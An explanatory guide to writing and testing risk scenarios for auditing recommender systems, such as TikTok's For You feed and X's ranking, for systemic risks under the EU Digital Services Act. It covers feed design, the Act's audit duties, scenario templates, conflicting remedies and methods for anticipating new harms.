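# Using risk scenarios to audit recommender systems and generative AI services for systemic risk

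## Recommender systems, systemic risk and the kinds of audit

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user of an online service sees. Recommenders fill the home page of YouTube and the For You feeds of TikTok and X, and they choose the video that starts when the last one ends. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which became law in 2022, requires the largest services to study and reduce the harm that these systems could do to people and society, and to undergo an audit every year. But the Act describes the harms in terms too broad to test directly, such as "negative effects on civic discourse". In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) therefore proposed writing and testing risk scenarios, which are short, concrete descriptions of how a particular service could harm particular people.

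### How a service builds a feed

Most large recommenders narrow down the available items in stages. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray et al., 2022), which draws on co-authors who work on such systems, describes the usual design. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what remains, possibly billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit this user at this moment. This stage has to be fast, so it selects broadly. Ranking scores every candidate, and those with the highest scores go into the feed. Many services add a re-ranking pass, which compares the leading items with one another so that a user does not get ten posts in a row on the same subject.

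The stages matter to an auditor because the same bad outcome can start in any of them, and the fix depends on which one. If a video about self-harm appears at the top of a teenager's feed, moderation may have missed it. The video may also have broken no rule, and a candidate generator matched it to something the teenager watched last week. Or the ranking model may have put it first among a thousand plausible candidates.

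Real systems are more complicated than the diagram. X has published much of its code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the 2025 version assembles the For You feed. The service gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't, ranks them, and mixes the highest-ranked posts with advertisements. It filters posts both before and after ranking, so moderation is not confined to the start of the process. In X's description of a newer version, released in May (X, 2026), the system checks for spam, violence and gore after it has selected the posts.

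The same description gives the scoring rule. A model predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking the post, replying, sharing, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Likes and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

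*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's feed, points out that a platform can easily change the weights. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Suppose that only likes and replies count, and that a like is worth 0.5 both before and after the change. A quarrelsome post with a 4% chance of a reply from some user and a 2% chance of a like scores 0.04 × 13.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.55 under the old weight. A holiday photo with a 1% chance of a reply and a 40% chance of a like scores 0.335, so it ranks lower. Under the new weight the quarrelsome post scores 0.21 and the photo 0.25, so the photo ranks higher, although the posts and the user are the same. An audit done under one set of weights may therefore be a poor guide to the feed after the weights change.

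After Facebook added emoji reactions in 2016, for example, it gave them five times the weight of a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. The company eventually backtracked, and Meßmer and Degeling report that users then received less problematic content.

The predictions are based on signals, which are anything the service records that helps it predict what a user will do. Users give some signals deliberately, such as a like or a block, and others without meaning to, such as watch time or a quick skip. Age, gender, device and account history can also be signals, as can the social graph, the record of who follows whom. TikTok relies much less on the social graph than older networks did and much more on what a person watches, and Instagram and YouTube have adopted the same approach in parts of their services. This gives users less control, since unfollowing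 an account does little in a feed that hardly depends on following. People in the industry call ranking by predicted reactions "optimising for engagement". Stray and colleagues stress that engagement is a proxy for value and can diverge from it, which is why many platforms add other signals, such as the credibility of a source.

Platforms such as YouTube and TikTok have several recommender systems rather than a single "algorithm", so an auditor has to pick a product as well as a platform. YouTube recommends things on its home page, in search, through autoplay, beside the current video and in its Shorts section. Each of these is a separate product with its own team and objectives, and an advertising system runs through all of them. TikTok has separate recommenders for the For You feed, the Following page and search suggestions, so a clean result for the Following page is no evidence about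 For You. A single stage of a recommender can also contain several algorithms. YouTube's developers have described one candidate generator that matches topics and another that uses how often people watch two videos together.

*TGR* (2026), an engineering paper, describes an industry-wide shift from a funnel of separate stages towards generative models, which can produce the whole list of recommendations directly. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, replaced its retrieval and ranking stages with a single model called OneRec. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) reports that one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two rounds of ranking in an experiment on live users at Yandex Music. However, *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) found that generative models most commonly serve as the candidate stage of an ordinary funnel. Where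 one model does everything, an auditor can no longer trace a fault to a particular stage. Bekavac and Mayer describe a related problem for auditors at X. The company's language model, Grok, now takes part in moderation, labelling and ranking, but its prompts and weights are missing from the published code.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties in the DSA fall on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them as very large online platforms or search engines. That group now includes ChatGPT. These services must look for "systemic risks", a phrase that the Act never defines. It gives a list instead, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the list as open-ended. (The EU's AI Act does define systemic risk, but separately and for AI models.)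 In the text that the Council of the European Union published, the four categories are:

1. the dissemination of illegal content;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, in particular dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.

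The last three categories cover any "actual or foreseeable" effect, so platforms must consider foreseeable harms even if they have not happened yet or no one else has documented them. Platforms must assess their risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Before launch there is no record of how the public uses the feature, so part of the assessment has to be working out what could go wrong.

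The Act requires platforms to consider how their recommenders, moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices influence each risk. They must also consider deliberate manipulation, for instance through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Gahntz and Pershan, in Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023), welcomed this as a departure from older debates, which focused on what platforms take down and gave little attention to what they amplify.

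Five articles of the Act come up constantly in audit work:

- **Article 34** requires platforms to identify, analyse and assess their systemic risks, in proportion to how severe and how probable they are.
- **Article 35** requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation measures, meaning changes that reduce those risks, such as testing and adapting a recommender.
- **Article 37** requires an independent audit, at least once a year and at the platform's expense, of whether the platform is complying with its duties under the Act.
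- **Article 40** gives regulators and approved researchers access to platforms' data.
- **Article 42** requires platforms to publish the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures and the audit report within three months of receiving that report, though they may remove confidential material.

### Assessments, paid audits and external audits

Risk assessments and algorithm audits are different, though people use "assessment" and "audit" almost interchangeably. A risk assessment is a broad, forward-looking study of what a service might do to people and society, including effects that nobody can observe on the service itself. Assessors can judge a harm plausible without measuring anything. An algorithm audit uses data to test one hypothesis about a system, for example that accounts with a stated age of 15 receive more dieting videos than accounts with a stated age of 30. The measurement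 can be very precise and still turn out not to matter. Meßmer and Degeling want both methods used because the risks of recommenders are often social but come from a specific piece of technology.

Who examines the system also matters a lot. The platform itself carries out the Article 34 risk assessment. Its staff have more access to the design documents, engineers and production settings than any outsider can expect, but they work for the company whose product they are judging.

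Under Article 37, the platform hires a firm to audit it. The Act calls this audit "independent", and *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), among others, calls it "external", but "paid audit" is plainer and harder to confuse with the work of outsiders. Auditors have good access. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), they can ask for data, algorithms, test environments and interviews with staff, and the platform may not influence their choice of methods. The Act also requires that the firm has not sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, does not audit the same platform for more than ten years running, and does not charge a fee that depends on the result.

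Even so, the auditor's independence is limited, because the platform chooses and pays the firm. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn of "audit capture", where dependence on the client biases the findings. The Commission's rules limit independence more subtly, by telling auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor compliance. An auditor who doubts a benchmark can add remarks, but a platform that met it still gets a verdict of "positive with comments". Meßmer and Degeling expected that paid auditors would mainly check whether a risk assessment existed, not whether it was valid.

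Anyone who studies a platform without a contract with it is doing an external audit, whether they are an academic, a journalist, a campaign group or a regulator. External auditors have no client to please, but their access varies greatly. The Commission and the national regulators can demand data and can make a platform explain the design, logic and testing of its recommenders. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status, which gives them access to non-public data for a specific project. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

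Other external auditors mostly work with public data and what users can see. Apart from regulators, the most independent auditors therefore tend to have the least access. Bekavac and Mayer note that auditors working this way can show how a system behaves but not why. *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024), a report for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, found that outside researchers had much less information than the other parties even when deciding what to study.

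### Why nobody can test a legal category as it stands

Even with better access, auditors would still have to decide what to test. Civic discourse, in the third category, is an example. A common worry is that recommenders mostly show people opinions they already hold and so divide society. Meßmer and Degeling separate this worry into three claims.

The "filter bubble" claim is that the recommender itself pushes users towards ever more uniform content. To test it, an auditor has to keep the user's own preferences out of the result. One way is to run simulated user accounts that follow a script and record whether their feeds narrow by more than the script can explain.

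The "echo chamber" is a claim about psychology. People like to connect with people who agree with them, and on this theory they would sort themselves into camps even without much help from a recommender. To test this, an auditor has to study the preferences that the previous test had to exclude. That requires evidence about real people's choices, because a simulated account has only the preferences its operator gave it.

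Polarisation is the hardening of political divisions in a society. An auditor cannot measure it from feed data, however much they collect. The evidence has to come from surveys of attitudes, comparisons between countries, or experiments in which some people leave the platform and others stay.

In practice, too, one of the three claims can hold without the others. Stray and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2022 and found that news personalisation did not seem to produce a less diverse selection than human editors did. The evidence on polarisation was mixed. Polarisation in the United States had begun rising decades before social media, and several countries with similar internet use showed no increase. When researchers paid Americans to stay off social media for several weeks, measures of polarisation on political issues fell slightly. When researchers tried to repeat the finding in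 Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off for two weeks instead scored higher on a measure of hostility between ethnic groups. The effect depended on how ethnically mixed their offline social networks were, which suggests that the platform had been giving some of them contact with other groups that they lacked offline.

Meßmer and Degeling add that research by 2023 suggested that filter bubbles and echo chambers were both "highly overestimated", and that exposure to opposing views, rather than isolation from them, might polarise people. If that is right, a platform could pass a filter-bubble test by making its feeds more varied, yet worsen polarisation by doing so. A test of whether feeds narrow would therefore neither establish nor rule out harm to civic discourse.

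Mental well-being, in the fourth category, presents the same difficulty in a simpler form. An auditor may be able to prove exposure, meaning what a service showed a user, but evidence that a feed spread posts about suicide doesn't establish that it damaged anyone's health.

The DSA offers little help with any of this. Before platforms submitted their first assessments in August 2023, Loi complained in *How to define platforms’ systemic risks to democracy* that the Act lists risks and contributing factors but contains no procedure for identifying a systemic risk. Three years later, according to *Click, Branch, Audit*, it was still an open question how to conduct the assessments, which rights to put first and which indicators to trust.

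Marsh collected more than 30 real cases and asked outside experts to argue for and against treating them as systemic risks. Only five sent full written replies, but in those replies and in discussions at several events, people often reached very different conclusions. Some thought that disinformation before an election counted as a systemic risk even if it was unlikely to change the result, while others wanted evidence of real-world impact. The conclusion could also depend on how a case was categorised. A deepfake of a politician, for example, might be treated as a risk to elections, human dignity or free expression, or as a risk related to gender-based violence.

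Marsh thinks a stricter definition of systemic risk in the Act could backfire, because a definition that required proof of causation or exact probabilities would exclude a lot of useful research. The category therefore stays broad, and the risk has to be specified for each case. A risk scenario does this by stating whom the service could harm, what distinguishes those people, what the harm is, which part of the service is involved and what the wider impact would be. An auditor can then tell which recommender to examine, what to measure there and which parts of the claim need evidence from outside the platform.

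## How to write a risk scenario

Meßmer and Degeling divide an audit into four steps. In the planning step, the auditors choose a platform, study how it works and bring together the people they need. Next they write scenarios and decide which ones to pursue. Then they devise several ways of measuring what a scenario describes, pick the best and collect the data. Finally they evaluate the results against the scenario, recommend mitigation measures and write a report detailed enough for someone else to repeat the audit.

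A platform's own staff, a paid firm and an outside researcher can all follow these steps, although their access will differ. The main benefit of a common process is that it makes audits comparable. Platforms change constantly, so a study of last year's feed can be compared with a study of this year's only if both tested the same thing, and a written scenario specifies what to test. An auditor can also use the scenario to repeat the test after the platform introduces a mitigation measure and check whether the harm has fallen.

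### Studying the platform first

Planning a risk scenario starts with choosing one platform and identifying the company's main goal, who uses the service, what type of media it carries, and which separate products it contains.

Reporting in the *New York Times* answered the first question for TikTok. The company tries to maximise daily active users and the time they spend in the app, because both bring in advertising revenue. That goal suggests two risks. The feed might hold people's attention with videos that are bad for them, or it might keep them watching for too long. An auditor of a shopping site, where the goal is a purchase, would start with different risks.

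TikTok's audience is young, which makes harm to minors more likely than it would be on a network for professionals. Many of its videos are still short, even though the company has raised its once very low limit on length. A user who watches twenty-second clips for an hour sees 180 of them, so a run of similar recommendations can build up in a single evening.

The For You feed is the obvious TikTok product to start with. The app opens on it, which steers people towards recommended videos and away from the accounts they chose to follow. But design only makes some behaviour more likely, so auditors also need to find out what people do. In a survey of 18- to 25-year-olds in Germany, 89% of TikTok users said they used the For You feed often or very often (Hohlfeld, Hess and colleagues, 2024, *TikTok's Impact on Consumer Rights*). A scenario about the Following page might be equally true but would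 probably matter less.

### The five parts of a scenario

The question "Does TikTok damage its users' mental health?" is too broad to answer. Meßmer and Degeling suggest first dividing users into those with a chronic mental health condition, those with an acute problem and those with neither. The auditor then asks what could happen to each group, which may produce many scenarios. The auditor writes up each one in five parts.

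The right-hand column below is the paper's example, based on a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation of the For You feed. The middle column shows how the same worry might be written too vaguely to test.

| Part | Too vague | The TikTok scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected party | Users | An individual user |
| Characteristics | Vulnerable | Early twenties, in a personal crisis |
| Harm | Poor mental health | Excessive exposure to videos that describe or show self-harm |
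| Platform involvement | TikTok's algorithm | The recommender system of the For You feed |
| Wider impact | Damage to society | A worse mental health crisis among young adults |

In one sentence, the scenario is roughly that the recommender behind TikTok's For You feed shows a young adult in a temporary personal crisis far too many videos about self-harm, and that this may worsen the mental health crisis among young adults in general.

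"Users" is too vague a description of the affected party because people use a service in different ways. Some only watch, some post for fun and some post for a living. Companies and charities have accounts too. The same change to a feed can help viewers and seriously harm someone who posts for a living. The affected party might not even use the service, as when posts target someone who has no account.

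A characteristic belongs in the scenario only if it changes the harm or the auditor needs it to limit the study. The personal crisis clearly changes the harm, since someone who is coping well may scroll past a video that would hurt someone who isn't. Age matters less in this scenario, though it connects the individual to the wider impact. Hohlfeld and colleagues, who wrote a scenario about shopping on TikTok, gave a reason for every limit they set. They left out minors because different laws partly apply to them, they have less access to credit cards and they experience different harms. They chose Germany so that the team could understand the language and context of the videos. The findings of a study with such limits don't cover anyone outside them.

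It also helps to describe how the characteristic shows up on the platform. In *D3.1 Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), a guide from the Slovak research institute KInIT, simulated accounts give their age and gender when they sign up, but they can signal their interests only by what they do. Users don't report a crisis when they register for TikTok either, so the recommender can respond to one only if it shows in their behaviour, such as lingering on videos about depression. The scenario should describe that behaviour.

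The harm should be something observable that happens to the affected party. The paper's example falls short of this because it lists only exposure to self-harm videos under "harm". It is safer to state separately that the person sees a large number of these videos and that the person feels worse or is more likely to self-harm as a result. An auditor who confirms the first claim is then less likely to write as if the second were also true.

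To describe platform involvement, a scenario has to name both a product and a mechanism. The one-sentence scenario names the For You feed as the product but doesn't explain why the feed would show this person such videos. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (2026), described a mechanism that fits, in which the feed recommends more of one type of content the more a user interacts with it. Adding this mechanism turns the scenario into a chain of events, each of which an auditor can look for. The person lingers on a sad video, TikTok records the watch time as a sign of interest, similar videos follow, and lingering on those strengthens the signal.

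Changing the mechanism changes the scenario, even if the person and the feed stay the same. Meßmer and Degeling also suggest that TikTok could harm someone in a crisis whatever the videos are about, by keeping them scrolling when they might have seen friends or family. A more varied feed might end the rabbit hole without reducing the scrolling. In February 2026 the Commission made a separate preliminary finding about features that encourage prolonged use, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

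The wider impact is the effect beyond the individual, and Meßmer and Degeling concede that it may be the hardest part to assess. It needs its own argument. For the TikTok scenario, the argument would be that many young adults in crisis use the For You feed, that the exposure makes a substantial share of them worse, and that those made worse are numerous enough to affect the mental health of young adults as a group. If any of these premises is false, the feed could still be seriously harming some people without having the wider impact.

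### Scenarios whose remedies conflict

To address the rabbit hole, TikTok could demote videos about self-harm so that fewer people see them, or break up runs of similar videos. Either remedy could hurt somebody else, and a scenario from the same risk category can describe how.

Take demotion first. Meßmer and Degeling sketch the case of people who post encouraging videos about living with mental illness. Written out in full, the scenario might be:

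*TikTok's moderation system mistakes a support community's videos for harmful content and hides them from most For You feeds without telling the people who posted them. The community loses its audience, members feel worse when posts about their own illness disappear, and mental illness becomes harder to discuss in public.*

Users call this kind of hidden demotion "shadow banning". According to the paper, it also raises questions of discrimination and free expression, so a harm to well-being can belong to the fundamental-rights category too.

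Breaking up runs of similar videos could instead hurt a viewer:

*A young adult who has stopped self-harming relies on the For You feed for videos by other people in recovery. TikTok starts spacing out videos on the same subject and replaces most of these with unrelated clips. The viewer loses a source of support, and fewer people in the same position find out where to get help.*

Reducing the risk in the rabbit-hole scenario means recommending fewer videos on the subject, or at least fewer in a row, while reducing the risk in these two scenarios means recommending more. Better classification would ease this conflict, since a system could in principle distinguish a video that encourages self-harm from one about recovery, but any such system will make mistakes.

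Suppose TikTok has 1,000 videos about self-harm, of which 400 are harmful and 600 supportive. On a lenient setting, the classifier demotes 240 of the harmful videos and 30 of the supportive ones. On a strict setting, it demotes 360 and 180. Moving from lenient to strict catches another 120 harmful videos but also demotes another 150 supportive ones. An auditor would report an improvement after testing only the rabbit-hole scenario, but would report that TikTok had made things much worse after testing only the support-community scenario.

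Similar conflicts can arise over reach. Meßmer and Degeling imagine a recommender that shows videos by people with nonconforming body types to users known for bullying comments. The natural remedy is to show the videos to fewer users or to choose those users more carefully. But they also imagine activists who post on behalf of the same people and lose their audience to shadow banning, and those activists need more reach.

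Some remedies avoid the problem. For example, TikTok could tell people when it has demoted their videos, without showing anyone more self-harm content. But an auditor who has written only one of the scenarios has no particular reason to look for such a remedy.

### Turning a scenario into a hypothesis

A scenario is always hypothetical, but there may already be evidence for parts of it. In the TikTok example, research could support the claim that people in a crisis are more vulnerable, and the *Wall Street Journal* had found rabbit holes of depressing videos. Nobody had established whether the two were connected in a way that increased the risk to a user's mental health. Meßmer and Degeling make that question the subject of the audit.

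The five parts still don't amount to an experiment. KInIT's guide is for audits with simulated accounts, and it requires six things:

- an audit question;
- the platform and the algorithm to test;
- the profiles of the simulated users;
- the actions those users take;
- the data to collect and the metrics to calculate;
- a timetable.

Both lists cover the user and the system. The five-part template has no separate entry for actions, metrics or time, so an auditor who starts from a risk scenario has to add them. An auditor who starts from KInIT's list could run a careful experiment without saying why the result matters, because that list has no separate entry for harm or wider impact.

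For the first half of the TikTok scenario, a testable hypothesis might be:

*After a week, accounts with a stated age of 22 that watch videos about depression to the end and skip most others will receive at least three times as many self-harm videos per hundred as otherwise identical accounts that treat cooking videos the same way.*

This could easily prove false, since the two groups might receive the same number, or the first might receive only slightly more. The original wording, "excessively exposed", is much harder to refute, because an auditor could call four self-harm videos excessive while another who works for the platform calls forty normal. Meßmer and Degeling accept that testing this scenario depends on how "excessive" is defined, but they don't offer a definition.

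A ratio alone is a poor definition of "excessive". If one in 1,000 videos shown to the cooking accounts is about self-harm, and four in 1,000 shown to the other accounts are, the hypothesis is true, but at 180 videos an hour even the other accounts get fewer than one self-harm video an hour. The auditor could add a minimum, such as five in every 100 videos, which would be nine an hour. The auditor should get this number from people who know about self-harm, and set it before seeing the data. If nobody can justify a number, it would be more honest to report how many self-harm videos the accounts were shown and leave out the word "excessive".

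If the hypothesis is false, the auditor has learned this only for this feed, in this period, and for accounts that behave in this way. Someone who searches for self-harm videos might see a very different feed.

KInIT used simulated accounts to test how TikTok responds to an interest in polarising topics. The feed strongly reinforced an interest in US politics, but it had a strong neutralising effect on interest in topics associated with misinformation. Averaging the results under the single category "polarising content" would have hidden both effects.

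The shopping scenario of Hohlfeld and colleagues also had a mixed outcome. They proposed that 18- to 25-year-olds in Germany overspend or run into hidden costs after seeing malicious or misleading ads in the For You feed, and that this lowers trust in consumer protection. Of the young people who had bought something through TikTok, 62% reported at least one bad experience, but 71% were satisfied with their purchases. When the team compared the results with data on online shopping in general, TikTok was only slightly riskier. The team's answer to whether the risk led to concrete harm was "Yes, …but!" The scenario's wording had not included this comparison, although the comparison strongly affected the verdict.

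The word "ads" was also a problem, because a hypothesis restricted to paid ads would have missed about half of the promotional videos. Up to 20% of the videos in the feeds the team collected were paid promotion, and roughly another 19% came from accounts trying to sell or promote something without paying TikTok for advertising.

### Common faults

Undefined words such as "excessive" are probably the easiest fault to fix. The other faults tend to show that the writer hasn't yet worked out how the harm would happen. Platforms' own risk assessments contain several examples.

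One fault in a risk scenario is to leave out the mechanism. In its 2024 assessment, X wrote that "bad actors can misuse the service" much as they misuse other social media, and that many risks on X are extensions of risks offline. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to the people who abuse its service. The passage is also useless as a scenario because it gives an auditor nothing to examine in X's own design. A better version would name something that X controls, such as the weight it gives to replies, and explain how someone could exploit it.

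One mistake is to name a risk but no product. In a policy paper, experts from the Action Coalition for Meaningful Transparency considered it inadequate for a platform to report a general risk to freedom of expression, according to a German-language summary published by CERRE (2023), a think tank. They wanted something closer to an account of how the rules for paying creators affect the amount of disinformation in one product.

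A list of risks built around content rules, however long, makes it easy to overlook harm from permitted posts or from features such as autoplay. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* describes an earlier Facebook assessment in which Meta sorted 122 risks into 19 "problem areas", most of which matched one or a few of its own content rules. By 2025 there were 22 problem areas. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) found that this arrangement suited the structure of Meta's teams but did not clearly connect the design of its products to the risks.

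A third fault is to describe a harm that nobody could observe. "The feed erodes young people's sense of self" may be true, but it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it. "Young people who use the feed after midnight sleep less" is narrower and could be shown to be false. Before rejecting a harm as unobservable, the author should consider who could observe it, because the company can often see when a teenager puts the phone down even though an outsider can't. Chapman and Steinberg read internal documents released in US lawsuits and found that Meta and TikTok had tracked compulsive and late-night use in detail, although little of that data appeared in the companies' European risk assessments. The lost-sleep scenario is therefore worth writing even if only someone with inside access could test it properly.

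The last fault is adding a wider impact to a scenario without arguing for it, as Meßmer and Degeling do. To link the For You feed to a mental health crisis among young adults, they cite press coverage of the crisis among US teenagers and note that emergency room visits by children and adolescents have been rising since 2009. But the rise began years before TikTok existed, and the person in their scenario is older, in their early twenties. The figures are evidence of a crisis, but they don't show that the feed makes it worse. If an author has no argument for the wider impact, it is better to label it a conjecture, so that readers don't take evidence that people were exposed to content as evidence of its effect on a whole generation.

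### Do scenarios make auditors too narrow?

A well-written scenario is specific, and one objection is that the auditor will find only what they already suspected. KInIT criticises earlier audits with simulated accounts on similar grounds. It argues that researchers typically devised their test scenarios by intuition and covered only a small part of the possible combinations of users, content and behaviour. The criticism seems fair, even though KInIT is promoting its own alternative.

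The TikTok scenario shows how this could happen. In the case it announced in November 2026, the Commission deliberately looked at videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials gave "what I eat in a day" videos as an example of content that can seem harmless on its own but does damage when repeated. The 2023 scenario got the mechanism right but described the content too narrowly. An auditor who counted only videos that describe or show self-harm, as the scenario suggests, could have found no problem with such a feed.

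Meßmer and Degeling defend scenarios partly by criticising the main alternative, a checklist. They argue that systemic risks arise from an interplay between a platform's design, its algorithms, its users and society, all of which change, and that a list of yes/no questions can't capture this. A platform can truthfully tick a box for "assesses risks to mental health" without knowing how its feed affects a person in crisis. Martin's report describes a similar real case in which, according to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of the relevant issues in its own assessments but had failed to analyse them properly.

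This is a good argument against using a checklist as the whole audit, but a weaker one against having a checklist at all. A checklist makes people consider the same subjects every time, including those that nobody on the team finds interesting, and a set of scenarios doesn't guarantee that. The paper seems to recognise this. It suggests drawing up a checklist, for each systemic risk, of people auditors should consider involving, and it expresses the hope of building a shared inventory of scenarios as a starting point for other assessments. It is probably best to use a checklist to decide where to look and scenarios to decide what to test there.

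A scenario can also begin with an unexpected observation. When Hohlfeld and colleagues started looking into TikTok, people were mostly discussing rabbit holes, polarisation, mental health and disinformation. The amount of promotional content in the For You feed startled them, and they based their consumer-protection scenario on it. They noticed it because they spent time on the platform before settling on a hypothesis, which is a practical reason not to rush the planning step.

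KInIT makes scenarios more general and lets software fill in the details. An auditor describes a population, such as 100 accounts with a certain mix of ages and interests, along with reusable actions such as "up-vote". The software then turns these into instructions for a particular platform and finds current videos. The team can repeat the same audit in another language, on another service or a year later, and a larger population covers more combinations than a researcher would choose by hand. But a person still has to supply the audit question. If nobody has thought to ask about recipe videos, a hundred simulated accounts won't help, so auditors also need ways to find harms that nobody has anticipated.

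## How to find scenarios that have not happened yet

Suppose a video platform plans to dub its videos automatically into every official EU language, so that its recommender can show them to people who don't speak the original language. If the platform assesses the feature before launch, it has no complaints to read and no feeds to measure, so it can only examine harms that somebody has thought of.

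A team can add scenarios to its list by inviting people with different knowledge, working through the design of the service, asking members of the public to write stories about the future, or having language models simulate a brainstorming session. The dubbing feature is an invented example that makes these methods easier to compare.

### Choosing a panel

Meßmer and Degeling want a mixed group of people to take part in every audit, whoever runs it. Their advice is roughly this:

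| Who | What they bring | Where they belong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected groups, users, civil society organisations | Experience of the harm and of the platform | Every assessment and audit |
| Researchers on the risk, such as psychologists | Knowledge of how the harm develops | Every assessment and audit |
| Researchers on auditing | Skill in collecting and evaluating data | Mainly paid and external audits |
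| Regulators, lawmakers, outside audit experts | Knowledge of the rules and of auditing in other fields | Paid and external audits |
| Lawyers | Knowledge of what the law requires | Any audit that has to meet a legal requirement |
| Litigators | Experience of suing platforms | External audits |
| Platform staff | Knowledge of how the product works | Risk assessments; elsewhere with caution |

A panel of users isn't enough, because affected groups can include people who have never opened the app. But Meßmer and Degeling consider users especially helpful in exploratory work, which looks for scenarios that nobody has written yet. A Maltese video-maker would probably think of losing viewers to dubbed videos from abroad, which might not occur to an engineer in California.

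The panel needs both kinds of researcher. A psychologist can turn a vague worry into a hypothesis about a particular harm, and someone who has run audits can tell which hypotheses could be tested with platform data and which need other evidence.

A platform's developers know how a feature works and what data its models were trained on, and its integrity team, which works on user safety, may already have studied the harm in question. But Meßmer and Degeling report that platforms instead offer outside auditors public policy staff, who usually lack the technical expertise. An auditor who speaks only to them will hear the company's opinion of its risks but learn little of what the developers and integrity team know.

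Involving platform staff can compromise an audit's independence. Meßmer and Degeling only advise auditors to think carefully about it, and add that platforms should supply data through public channels in any case. It seems reasonable to let staff supply facts but not make choices. An engineer who explains that dubbing happens after moderation improves the audit, but if the same engineer helps decide whether mistranslated health advice belongs on the list of scenarios, the company is helping to choose what auditors will test. As a precaution, the other panel members could write down their scenarios before they meet the staff, and record which ones the panel later drops and why.

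The choice of panel is also partly a choice of values. According to *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, people can define a risk only by reference to an interest or objective it would harm. A panel without video-makers might notice that video-makers would lose viewers and still not count that loss as a harm.

Panels also have practical weaknesses. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 papers, that workshops take a lot of time and that some participants engage much more than others. A panel of a dozen people can also draw on only a limited range of experiences.

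### Working from design features

Another approach is to begin with the parts of the service and ask how each could hurt someone. People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems*, a brief that civil society experts prepared for the European Commission before the first risk assessments in 2023, lists six ways in which recommenders may contribute to systemic risks:

1. They amplify "borderline" content, which the platform itself considers more likely to break its rules, because it drives engagement.
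2. They give more reach to users who provoke the strongest reactions, good or bad, which skews what is available towards divisive content.
3. They boost, protect or suppress some users over others, which can silence certain voices.
4. They use personal data to select content in ways that harm people's health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.
5. They include features designed to be addictive.
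6. They use personal data to select content in ways that discriminate.

An auditor can take each mechanism in turn and ask whom it could hurt in a given product. Under the second, dubbing could let someone whose insults used to reach only Hungarian speakers start quarrels all over Europe. Under the third, the platform might favour videos it can show in every language, at the expense of people who make videos about their own town. Scenarios that begin this way include a mechanism, which platforms' own assessments often leave out. The brief also lists technical information that would let auditors check the mechanism, including a recommender's architecture, training data and loss function (the quantity a model learns to minimise).

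However, the list comes from existing research, so it is better for transferring known harms to new products than for finding new ones. It contains nothing that would lead an auditor to think of a mistranslation that reverses a doctor's advice. It is also not independent of the panel approach, since Meßmer and Degeling both contributed to the list. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

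People vs Big Tech also calls these mechanisms hypotheses, because researchers had lacked the data to verify that particular features caused particular harms, and people still disputed how much was due to design and how much to ordinary human behaviour. This uncertainty hardly matters when an auditor is drawing up a list, but it would matter a lot if someone cited the list as evidence.

### Asking the public for stories

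Under the DSA, companies do much of the work of anticipating harm, and they may concentrate on the risks that disrupt their business least. Outside experts can overlook harms they have never experienced. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) make both criticisms in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* and propose collecting many short stories about the future from a wide range of people. They call this method "scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning", where "sociotechnical" means that the stories should describe people interacting with a technology.

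A study has these steps:

1. The researchers recruit people with different backgrounds, such as developers, professionals who use the technology and ordinary users, including members of marginalised groups.
2. They explain what the technology can do, what its limits are and how it is developing, and give criteria for a good story.
3. Each participant writes a story about the technology's future impact. This can happen in a survey or a workshop, but people write alone.
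4. Participants then reflect on their stories. The researchers may ask which values made the harm seem important, what could prevent it, or whether a proposed law would help.
5. The researchers label the impacts in each story, group the labels into themes and work out how the themes are related.
6. They count how often each impact appears, keeping quotations from the stories. If the sample is large enough, they can compare groups of writers.

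For the dubbing feature, someone might write about a father with diabetes who trusts a bad video because the synthetic voice sounds like his doctor. The story supplies a person, a relevant characteristic and a harm, which are the first three parts of the risk scenario template. It also raises a question about the choice of voice that probably wouldn't have come up from the list of design features.

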